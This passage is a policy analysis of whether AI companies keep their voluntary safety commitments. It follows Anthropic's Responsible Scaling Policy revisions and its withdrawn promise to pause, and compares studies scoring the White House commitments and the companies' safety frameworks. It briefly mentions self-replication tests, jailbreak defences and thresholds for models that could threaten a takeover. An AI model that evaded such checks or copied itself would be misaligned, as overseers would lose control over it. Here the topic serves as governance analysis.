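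The remaining differences are mostly in emphasis. Human feedback was the largest category in the 2024 study, but Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour methods that would soon improve products over speculative ones, such as having AI systems debate each other. Magma would come to favour the speculative methods as its models became harder to supervise. It would also study how AI agents behave in groups, which matters more as companies deploy more of them.

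Other gaps are weaker evidence about a company's motives. Clymer's Magma expects AI to automate AI research within three years, so it might reasonably neglect work on replacing today's training methods if that work would take decades. A developer concerned only with preventing catastrophe would also leave most research on copyright and financial advice to others, although Strauss and colleagues have good reasons to want it done.

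## Anthropic's promise to pause

An AI company gives up much less by publishing safety research than by stopping work on its next model. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop developing its models if they became dangerous faster than it could build safeguards for them. It withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026. People had argued from the first weeks about whether the promise would last, and some wrote down their predictions.

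### The first version

In version 1.0 of its RSP, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the precaution levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. It put Claude 2 at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people make biological weapons. It would also reach ASL-3 if it completed half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive without human help.

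Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would need security good enough that terrorists and criminals were unlikely to steal the model, and even a state could steal it only at significant expense. Before deploying one, it would need leading experts to try and fail to get seriously dangerous help from the model. If Anthropic could build such models before it could meet these standards, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

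Anthropic intended the tests to give early warning. It measured progress in effective compute, which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. It wanted the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, and it would repeat them each time effective compute grew fourfold. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, the tests should trigger at 100. If they didn't trigger at 99 units, Anthropic would test again at 396, still well below 600.

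If the tests triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It could resume if the tests turned out to have been too cautious. Otherwise it would have to wait for the safeguards.

The policy allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI could help to stop it. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments first and explain its decision publicly as far as possible. Anthropic added in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

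Anthropic could also change the policy. The board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic expected most changes to be small.

### From version 2.0 to version 3.4

In October 2024, Anthropic restated the promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) as a "public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until adequate safeguards were in place. But the new version had a much wider escape clause than the 2023 one, which had required something like a rogue state. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point to a footnote under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate.

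Version 2.0 also dropped the sixfold margin and raised the maximum time allowed between tests from three months to six. In its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits some small lapses under the first version, including a round of tests that finished three days late.

Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1, kept the promise to pause but dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May, version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of people getting around a model's restrictions. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards the same month, so it avoided a pause partly by improving its security and partly by narrowing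 the standard.

Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was a complete rewrite. It removed four things:

- the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards;
- the ladder of safety levels, which had set requirements two levels beyond current models;
- the company's own commitment to protect more dangerous models from theft by states;
- the lower of two thresholds for AI that can do AI research, along with a promise to make a detailed case for safety once a model crossed it.

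Anthropic kept most of the stricter safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It said that it would promote these but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". But it committed to keeping its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did. It also said it would publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report assessing the danger from its models, including some it used only internally.

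An appendix contains what is left of the promise to pause. It applies only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay such a model until it can make a strong case for safety. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety and Anthropic cannot yet match them. The first kind of delay ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. This resembles the leader's behaviour in the 2013 race model, in which a company can take only the precautions its lead allows.

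| Version | When Anthropic promises to pause or delay | What releases it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Its safeguards are not ready for its next models | An extreme emergency |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | The same | A competitor reaches a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | It has a clear lead, or all its close competitors are demonstrably safe | It loses the lead, or a close competitor is not demonstrably safe |

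According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not keep up. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if Anthropic is well ahead.

Anthropic then published four revisions by July. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought best, and version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), revised the threshold for automated AI research again. It also states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover. No event could show that Anthropic had broken this promise, because the company could always say it had considered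 a pause and decided against it.

### What people expected

METR, then called ARC Evals, advised Anthropic on the first version. A week after that version was released, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out what a good policy should contain, including readiness to pause until safeguards caught up. METR also suggested an escape clause that would let a company continue if its competitors posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including intensive campaigning for regulation. But the company would have to tell its employees, board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

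METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. It said so in a paragraph it revised that October, after readers worried that it was presenting RSPs as a substitute for regulation.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who had helped draft the policy, gave the most hopeful account. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger (2023) imagined companies promising to stop at certain capabilities and governments then turning those promises into law. Once models could threaten a takeover, developers would have to show that they understood what was happening inside those models. Any developer that could not would have to stop and move its resources into finding out.

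Hubinger called this one story of success, not necessarily what he expected by default, so later events do not refute it. He thought companies would find the promises easy to make because the strictest conditions applied only to future models, and people give up possible future gains more readily than gains they already have. In hindsight, the same observation could also have led an incentive analyst to predict that Anthropic would drop the conditions when those models arrived.

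RSPs also had early doubters. That October Siméon Campos, who led the nonprofit SaferAI, mainly criticised their design, calling them poor risk management largely because they did not say how much risk was acceptable. One participant in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, an online dialogue, called Anthropic's policy "basically an RSP IOU on the most important questions", and the participants' list of topics to discuss included whether companies would follow through. A commenter elsewhere came closer to a forecast, arguing that competition would make it hard for any company to pause for more than a few months.

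Later forecasts were more definite. The critics who wrote in 2024 that financial pressure would determine companies' behaviour expected companies to discard RSPs once the policies became inconvenient. In January 2025, Greenblatt predicted that no company would pause alone because it lacked a safety case. Around the same time, a reviewer of Hubinger's post wrote that voluntary policies seemed unlikely to make companies pause on their own until they reached a reasonable level of safety. In November 2025, Mikhail Samin argued that nobody should trust Anthropic unless its governance changed.

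The 2024 forecast deserves the most credit because it predicted that companies would abandon their promises, not just whether they would pause. It was right about the most important promise but too sweeping about the rest, since Anthropic kept the policy, maintained its existing safeguards and took on new reporting duties. Greenblatt's forecast has held for the long pause he had in mind. Samin's essay was a timely warning about the company as a whole, but it appeared three months before the change, by which time Anthropic had been working on the new policy for most of a year.

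### A bet on a one-month pause

In October 2023 Hubinger argued about the policy with Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that hosts much of the online debate about AI risk. Hubinger thought there was a substantial chance that the commitments would force Anthropic to pause, and Habryka set up a play-money prediction market to test this. Traders in the market, *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments*, bet on whether the security commitments in force on 28 October 2023 would make Anthropic stop scaling for a month or longer.

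Habryka and Hubinger would decide the answer together. If they disagreed, Habryka would ask five other people in turn, beginning with Shlegeris. The market would stay open until Anthropic reached ASL-4 or until neither of them expected the answer to change. When a trader asked what would happen if Anthropic changed its commitments, Habryka said he would resolve the market to "No" unless the new commitments were at least roughly as strong, because otherwise the original ones would not have mattered.

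In a copy of the page saved in October 2025, the price implied an 11 per cent chance of a pause. By the start of April 2026, it had fallen almost to zero. Under Habryka's rule, the February rewrite points to "No".

Traders were right to doubt that Anthropic would pause, but the market is a weak test of whether the company was sincere. "No" is also the correct answer if a company finishes its safeguards in time, which the policy was supposed to encourage. "Yes" could have been misleading too, because Anthropic might have stopped for a month or two, made token improvements and carried on, as one trader worried. That trader put the chance of a pause long enough to solve the problems at about 5 per cent.

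Even taken at face value, the result shifts the odds only slightly. If a supporter of the policy had put the chance of a pause at 50 per cent (an invented figure), a "No" would favour the market's forecast over the supporter's by 0.89 ÷ 0.5, or about 1.8 to 1. A market on whether Anthropic's promise to pause would still stand in 2026 would have been more informative.

### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the nearcasts about Magma, also worked with METR on the original idea of RSPs. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, began pushing for a new policy the next month, and led the rewrite. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, so his household has a large financial interest in the company. But he has explained the change in more detail than anyone else, and several of his points are damaging to Anthropic.

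Karnofsky says RSPs were originally meant to push companies to build safeguards urgently, try out practices that governments could later require, and help people agree about which capabilities were dangerous. None of these goals required an unbreakable promise. He says that a long voluntary pause was never a central goal, and that he never wanted responsible companies to slow down alone while others raced ahead. He accepts that Anthropic let people think otherwise.

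In his view, the original plan failed mainly because of a grey zone in which a model can't be shown to be either safe or dangerous. The plan assumed that a model would one day cross a clear line, after which Anthropic would add safeguards and use its evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act.

In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a good case that the biological weapons risk from its best model was low, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards. More than nine months later, after paying for a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. To illustrate the difficulty with hypothetical numbers, suppose a company can call a model safe only if the chance of serious danger is below 2 per cent, while governments will act only if it is above 60 per cent. If the company's evidence suggested a 20 per cent chance, it would have to stop but could not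 persuade anyone else to.

Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the next safety level within two years, which would call for protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no way to provide this so soon without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be much the same. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 (2026) cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest level of security was "currently not possible".

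These requirements also distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged the company to stop or slow down, and Karnofsky saw little public benefit in that. He felt great pressure to find that models fell short of the thresholds, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. Still, outsiders should now put less trust in its earlier findings that models were below a threshold, because the people who made them knew that the opposite finding would have required the company to stop or slow down.

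Karnofsky thinks a pause by Anthropic alone would probably backfire now. Competitors would see an opportunity, and the public would think Anthropic was raising a false alarm. A company that is winning a race is also more believable when it proposes that everyone stop. He can imagine circumstances in which pausing alone would be right, but they depend too much on politics and the available evidence for him to define in advance.

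Some people asked why Anthropic didn't keep the old policy and use its escape clause when the time came. Karnofsky replied that staff would have had two incompatible plans, one for safeguards they could achieve and one for those they could not. He also feared that nobody would react when Anthropic used the clause, and that other companies would learn they could drop such promises without consequences.

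Williams and Freund found much of this persuasive. They were unhappy with the change at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives, which they saw as pausing and falling behind, or keeping the promise and then using the escape clause. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

The defence is weakest on Anthropic's efforts to persuade others. If only collective action can make AI safe, Anthropic should have been campaigning hard for regulation, and Williams and Freund thought it did less than its own reasoning called for. A commenter argued more sharply that, as its models approached the thresholds, Anthropic could have announced that neither it nor anyone else could tell whether the models were safe, and asked for government action or an agreement among companies. Anthropic never made an appeal on that scale, so its failure to create a consensus is little evidence that one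 was impossible.

The timing also gives some support to the cynics. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower threshold for AI research, but that it was becoming hard to be confident about this. Version 3.0 then removed that threshold. Karnofsky had been pressing for changes for a year, so his reasons predate the announcement. But Anthropic would have had less reason to finish the rewrite if its promise had been easy to keep.

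### Tied to the mast

People who relied on Anthropic's policy often compared it to the ropes that tied Odysseus to the mast, which kept him from steering towards the Sirens when he heard their song. They expected Anthropic to want to break its promise one day and thought the policy would stop it from doing so.

Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company in advance. He was asking them about the disputed assurance on not advancing the frontier, and in almost every conversation they contrasted that assurance with the RSP, which they said was an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. He exempts Karnofsky, whose statements to him had always been more cautious.

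Other critics said people had chosen jobs because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen surprisingly few details of who promised what to whom. Hubinger said critics had misread his argument, which was that the policy stated clearly when Anthropic would pause, not that Anthropic would never change it. Habryka answered that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the terms whenever it disagrees with them.

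Habryka's conversations were private, but Anthropic's own documents support his side. Version 1.0 described the ASL-3 requirements as "difficult, binding constraints" that might matter within a year or two. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government's proposals, said the company was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's most notable feature. An ordinary reader would have concluded that Anthropic meant to pause whether or not its competitors did.

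Karnofsky's account of the original idea fits METR's document better than Anthropic's. METR suggested from the beginning that a company might carry on because of its competitors. Anthropic's first version allowed this only in an extreme emergency, and its footnote rejected the reasoning about other companies' models that Anthropic adopted a year later. A close reader of version 2.0 in October 2024 could have seen that the promise had become conditional, but the new clause was in a footnote, and the summary at the front still described a public commitment.

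A responsible developer could have dropped the promise too. Clymer's Magma does not slow down alone when it is level with its competitors, and Greenblatt would often not want a careful company to stop. But such a developer would have had good reason to use METR's wording from the start and to correct employees who told people the policy was binding. The incentive model better explains why Anthropic did neither. The promise attracted recruits and goodwill from 2023, and would require little sacrifice until dangerous models arrived.

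### What the policy achieved

Anthropic later withdrew its promise to pause, but the promise had already changed what the company did. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have become as good at resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) without something very much like the RSP. Researchers developed Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations for help with weapons, largely because the policy required strong protection before Anthropic could deploy an ASL-3 model.

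Inventing the classifiers was only part of the work. Engineers had to build them into every product and keep their running costs low. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that companies reselling Claude used the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities or doubted that the danger was real. Karnofsky thinks that without a public goal, only some teams would have done their part, leaving the protection weak.

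The policy also led Anthropic to expand its security work. The company focused on measures such as limiting how quickly data can leave its network, which makes it harder to steal a very large file like a model's weights. Karnofsky is less sure that this was the best use of effort, and worries that Anthropic neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack. He is also unsure that the jailbreak defences were worth all the resources they took.

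Those doubts make his account more believable, though it is still an insider's judgement of what would have happened otherwise. His account counts against the view that the policy was only for show. The classifiers annoyed paying customers to protect outsiders from a rare disaster, a kind of harm that commercial pressure should lead a company to neglect.

The policy worked mostly through office routine. Employees knew that the goal was public and that their leaders supported it, so anyone who endangered it had to explain why. After Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, colleagues would tell anyone who wanted to weaken a safeguard that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Allison's organisational model predicts that a written procedure can affect people this way even if they do not share its purpose.

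The parts of the policy that lasted seem to be those that burdened the company least. Anthropic says that it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", and version 3.0 keeps them. It withdrew the requirements that might have stopped its work for years. Karnofsky similarly concludes that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He hopes that the Roadmap will have the same effect as the old policy, because missing a goal would embarrass the company and count against staff in performance reviews. These are milder consequences than having to stop training models, and he admits that he can't be confident they will be enough.

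### Who saw it coming

After the rewrite, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever had any faith in the RSP. He asked people to notice that he had been right to call it empty.

One reader looked for where he had said so beforehand, and found a passage in his 2025 book about executives who convince themselves that they must reach powerful AI first, an old post that seemed to give Anthropic some credit for testing its models continuously, and work by his institute on the limits of safety tests. None of these contained a prediction that Anthropic would abandon its policy, and the reader suspected that he had come up with the explanation after the fact.

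Habryka replied that he had been at a 2024 conference where Yudkowsky made several such predictions to Anthropic staff, in front of perhaps 30 people. The reader accepted that those who were there should give Yudkowsky credit, and offered to do the same if more of them came forward. But witnesses would probably remember a two-year-old conversation slightly differently, and people who weren't there couldn't know how confident Yudkowsky had been or what else he had predicted that day. Habryka and the reader mostly agreed by the end.

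Yudkowsky probably said something close to what he now claims, since Habryka has named an occasion and others could contradict him. But without its wording, the prediction is weak evidence in a comparison of the two models. The word "empty" could mean that Anthropic would weaken the policy or that it would never build the safeguards the policy requires, and the second prediction would have been wrong.

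Some people who had been more hopeful said they had been mistaken. One told Habryka that his view of RSPs had held up better than their own, and planned to write about why. Hubinger said people should now expect less from RSPs, because his case for them had always depended on governments turning them into law. Karnofsky said he would have argued for a much less ambitious first version if he had known how hard it would be to revise.

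The way the policy failed surprised nearly everyone. A company can lose the ability to show that a model is safe long before it can show that the model is dangerous. Critics had complained that the policy's thresholds were vague, but when someone asked for evidence that anybody had predicted this grey zone, nobody produced a clear example. The closest was a remark by Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, that there was a wide range in which nobody could tell whether a model was safe. He was describing a problem the company had already met.

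The incentive model did well on the main question, but it gave little reason to expect Anthropic to announce the change before it had to. A company that cared only about its reputation might have left the promise in place until it had to choose between the promise and a profitable AI model. One of the harshest critics of the rewrite credited Anthropic for announcing the change early, but predicted that it would use its competitors as an excuse to go ahead almost regardless of the risk. The critic promised to admit the mistake publicly if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at serious cost to itself, but did not say how long the pause would have to be.

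## Promises made to governments

Anthropic wrote its own promise to pause and could change it without anyone else's agreement. In 2023 and 2024, governments collected the same promises from many companies at once, which makes it possible to compare how companies with very different businesses treated them.

### What the companies signed

In July 2023 seven companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed in September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

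1. attack their own models before release to find dangers, a practice known as red-teaming;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights from thieves and disloyal staff;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them;
6. report publicly what their models can do, where they fail and how they did in safety tests;
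7. do research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. use AI on large problems such as climate change and cancer.

The three-page text contained no penalties, and nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies complied. At first it covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company that never surpassed GPT-4 had no obligations for its models. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

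Sixteen companies made a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the point at which a severe risk, unless reduced, would be "intolerable". They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. These promises were also voluntary, but the deadline made it easy to check whether each company had published a framework.

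Four more companies signed later, and METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung are on neither this list nor METR's.

The deadline seems to have mattered. Meta, which had no framework in 2024, published one a week before the Paris summit. xAI dated its first draft 10 February 2025, the day the summit opened.

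### Sixteen companies and thirty questions

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 White House signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For red-teaming, they asked whether a company tested its models internally, whether it used outside testers, and whether the tests covered every danger the White House text listed.

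Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole group settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues counted only documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports.

On average, the companies satisfied 53.3 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 25 out of 30 (83.3 per cent), followed by Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3). Apple came last with 4 out of 30 (13.3 per cent), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

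The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect the commitments suited the first group's business better. The scores support this. Six of the seven early signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, and those six averaged 74.4 per cent. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7, below the September average. Signing early seems to have mattered less than being a large developer of frontier models. Some later signatories hardly develop models, so a promise to protect model weights is nearly meaningless for them.

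Protecting model weights had the lowest average score of the eight commitments. The published paper gives the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. The difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero on this commitment in the text but gets full marks in the table of a longer version. Most companies scored zero either way.

### Cheap promises and costly ones

An analyst using the incentive model would expect companies to keep promises that are easy to fulfill and easy for outsiders to see, and to neglect those that are hard to fulfill and hidden. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of measured and unmeasured work implies much the same. But nobody seems to have published this forecast for the White House commitments in 2023.

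The averages in the table below come from Wang and colleagues. The ratings for cost and visibility are rough judgements that a reader could reasonably dispute.

| Commitment | Cost to the company | Visible to outsiders? | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | Medium | Yes | 92% |
| Public reporting | Low | Yes | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | Medium | Mostly | 55% |
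| Sharing information about risks | Low to join a forum, higher to share secrets | Partly | 53% |
| Red-teaming | High | Partly | 35% |
| Work on society's large problems | Medium | Yes | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | Low | Yes | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | High | No | 17% or 23% |

The top and bottom of the table fit the prediction. The score for marking AI-generated content is slightly inflated, because companies whose models don't generate audio or images got the points automatically. The average among the eight companies whose models do was still 84 per cent.

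The scores on rewards for reporting flaws don't fit the incentive model. A large company can easily afford these rewards and has to advertise them for them to work, yet eight companies scored zero. The explanation that companies don't want outsiders to find embarrassing faults would have been more convincing if an incentive analyst had offered it before the scores came out. Work on society's large problems is good publicity and also scored poorly, partly because no company met the indicator for helping citizens understand the technology.

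The incentive model does better when indicators within the same commitment are compared. Every company had joined a forum for sharing information, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing it with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Similarly, every company reported what its model could do, which is also a form of advertising, but only five reported the results of safety evaluations. Both kinds of report are equally visible, so companies probably favoured capability reports because they do more to sell the product or take less work.

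### When silence scores zero

Wang and colleagues give no points to a company that keeps a promise without telling anyone. This is fair when the company promised to report publicly. But a company can protect its model weights without telling anyone, so the score is a poor guide to whether it does.

If 80 per cent of companies protect their weights well but only a quarter of those describe how, the average score is 20 per cent. The average is also 20 per cent if only 20 per cent of companies protect their weights well and all of them describe how. The low score for a promise whose fulfilment outsiders can't see is therefore partly a product of the method, and it doesn't confirm that companies neglect such promises.

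Wang and colleagues accept that a company that revealed everything about its security would help thieves. They reply that each security indicator was satisfied by at least one company, so the others could probably say more without harm.

The incentive model also may not predict poor security. Stolen weights could give a competitor a product that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so a company interested only in money should guard them carefully against other companies. It would have less reason to pay for defences against a foreign state, since much of the harm from such a theft would fall on other people. The indicators don't distinguish between defences against companies and defences against states.

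The scoring is sometimes too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for helpful steps even when they also did things that undermined those steps. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The study also had no comparison group of similar companies that had not signed, so it can't show how much the signatories would have done anyway.

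### Late reports

The White House signatories promised to publish a report with each significant new model, and the Seoul signatories promised to be open about how they were carrying out their commitments. Companies mostly do both through system cards. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public without a system card. It said the release was experimental and a card would follow when the model became generally available. Google published a short card about three weeks later, after critics complained. That August, about 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises.

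xAI never signed the White House commitments, but it did sign the Seoul ones. In July 2025 it launched Grok 4 without a card, although its own framework promised to share evaluation results, as Stelling and colleagues point out. A card followed in August. They also note that Grok 4's results on tests of hacking ability exceeded the thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final version of the framework, which xAI released a month after the model, no longer contained those thresholds.

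These delays are evidence against the simple forecast that companies keep cheap, visible promises. A system card costs very little compared with training a model, and anyone can see when it is missing. The delays probably happen because a company can't write a useful card until it has finished testing, so publishing on time may mean launching late. If so, cards should be late more often when a rival has just launched a strong model, which someone could check by comparing the dates.

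A responsible developer would have published the model card before releasing the model. Customers need to know about a model's dangers before they build it into their products, and outside researchers need the same information while they can still object to the release. Google's defence that the model was experimental would be stronger if it had limited access to a few testers, but members of the public were already using it.

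### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, allowing it to adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would still have to be more protective than the other developer's.

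Anthropic had adopted a similar clause six months earlier. The case for such clauses is reasonable, because OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing help that people can already get from another company's model. But the companies in Seoul had agreed to decide which risks were intolerable, and these clauses make that decision depend partly on what the least careful company does.

Suppose that every company blocks 99 per cent of requests for help with weapons, until one launches a model that blocks only 80 per cent. OpenAI could lower its own standard to 85 per cent and still be more protective than that company, if it judged that the change added little to the overall risk. A third company with a similar clause could then cite both of them to justify lowering its own standard. Stelling and colleagues warn that several companies now measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let the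 whole industry weaken its standards.

This fits both the 2013 race model and Greenblatt's forecast about the more responsible companies. But OpenAI has only given itself permission to weaken its safeguards, and the conditions, which include announcing the change, would make it embarrassing to do so quietly. A company that cared only about winning would have had little reason to promise an announcement.

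### Grading the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept. The researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, giving less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will".

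The scores were low, with a median of 18 per cent. Anthropic got 34 per cent for the policy it had before the February 2026 rewrite, and OpenAI got 33. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, got 24, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16. Cohere came last with 8.

The companies' frameworks fell far short of what their competitors had already written, as well as of the standards of nuclear power, which a young industry could hardly be expected to match. A framework that copied the best existing passage for every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The gap was widest for responsibility and oversight, where the best passages together would have scored 75 per cent and the median framework scored 20 per cent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

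Companies avoid promising to hire auditors and risk officers, perhaps because these roles give someone other than the chief executive a reason, and possibly the authority, to object to a launch. The roles cost little compared with computing power, so an analyst who considered only money would have wrongly expected companies to make this promise.

Because this scoring covers documents, a company can improve its score by promising more, whether or not it keeps its promises. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, which also considered what companies did, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. G42's third place also calls for some caution because SaferAI helped write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. Thresholds are also hard to compare across frameworks. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), this lets a company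 justify releasing a model quickly while claiming to meet commitments like those of its competitors.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published newer grades in July in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its reviewers gave nine companies' safety frameworks grades from B- to F. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at dangerous thresholds.

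The index is also relevant to the question Linch asked in 2024, whether a company's conduct or its position is the better guide. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives overall scores of 2.66 out of a possible 4.3 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI, which led on conduct in 2024, were still ahead of Google DeepMind, although Google DeepMind had more secure revenue. This is only modest evidence that conduct is the better guide, because the index rewards transparency and so may miss good practices that Google doesn't disclose.

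### When the promises became law

In 2025 governments began to make some of these promises binding. Developers of the most powerful models can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice. The code requires them to maintain a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and send every update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

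California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, lets the state fine large developers up to $1 million each time they break their own frameworks. The law also forbids them to mislead the public about their compliance and requires them to publish a report on the risks of each new frontier model. A system card can serve as this report if it contains the required information, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A launch like Grok 4's would now risk a fine as well as bad publicity.

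The law could also weaken companies' promises, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own promises has a reason to promise less or to write more vaguely. The incentive model fairly clearly predicts this, and companies revise their frameworks often enough to test the prediction.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced individual commitments through twelve revisions. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75 per cent) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document or a non-binding section. If the 173 new commitments are included and each counts as a strengthening, that share falls to 48 per cent. Neither figure weights commitments by importance.

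Zhu also checked whether a reader of only the company's own account of a revision would learn what had changed. For 64 per cent of material changes the reader would not, although in about half of these cases the account mentioned the general topic. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger as AI that sped up research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with recent years. When it removed the number, it announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

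Companies failed to identify 70 per cent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened one. An incentive analyst would expect this, since companies like to announce good news. Zhu doesn't claim the omissions were deliberate, because the people who write these accounts may simply be most enthusiastic about what they have added. The exact figures are uncertain because AI models did much of the classification and only Zhu checked it by hand.

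SB 53 has made little visible difference to these revisions. The share of changes that companies failed to identify was 60 per cent before the law took effect and 67 per cent afterwards, while the share that weakened a commitment fell from 78 to 72 per cent. Three revisions before the law and five after are too few to read much into either difference, so the prediction that the law would make companies retreat from their commitments faster has no support yet. The law requires a company to publish a reason for a material change within 30 days, but not to list what changed.

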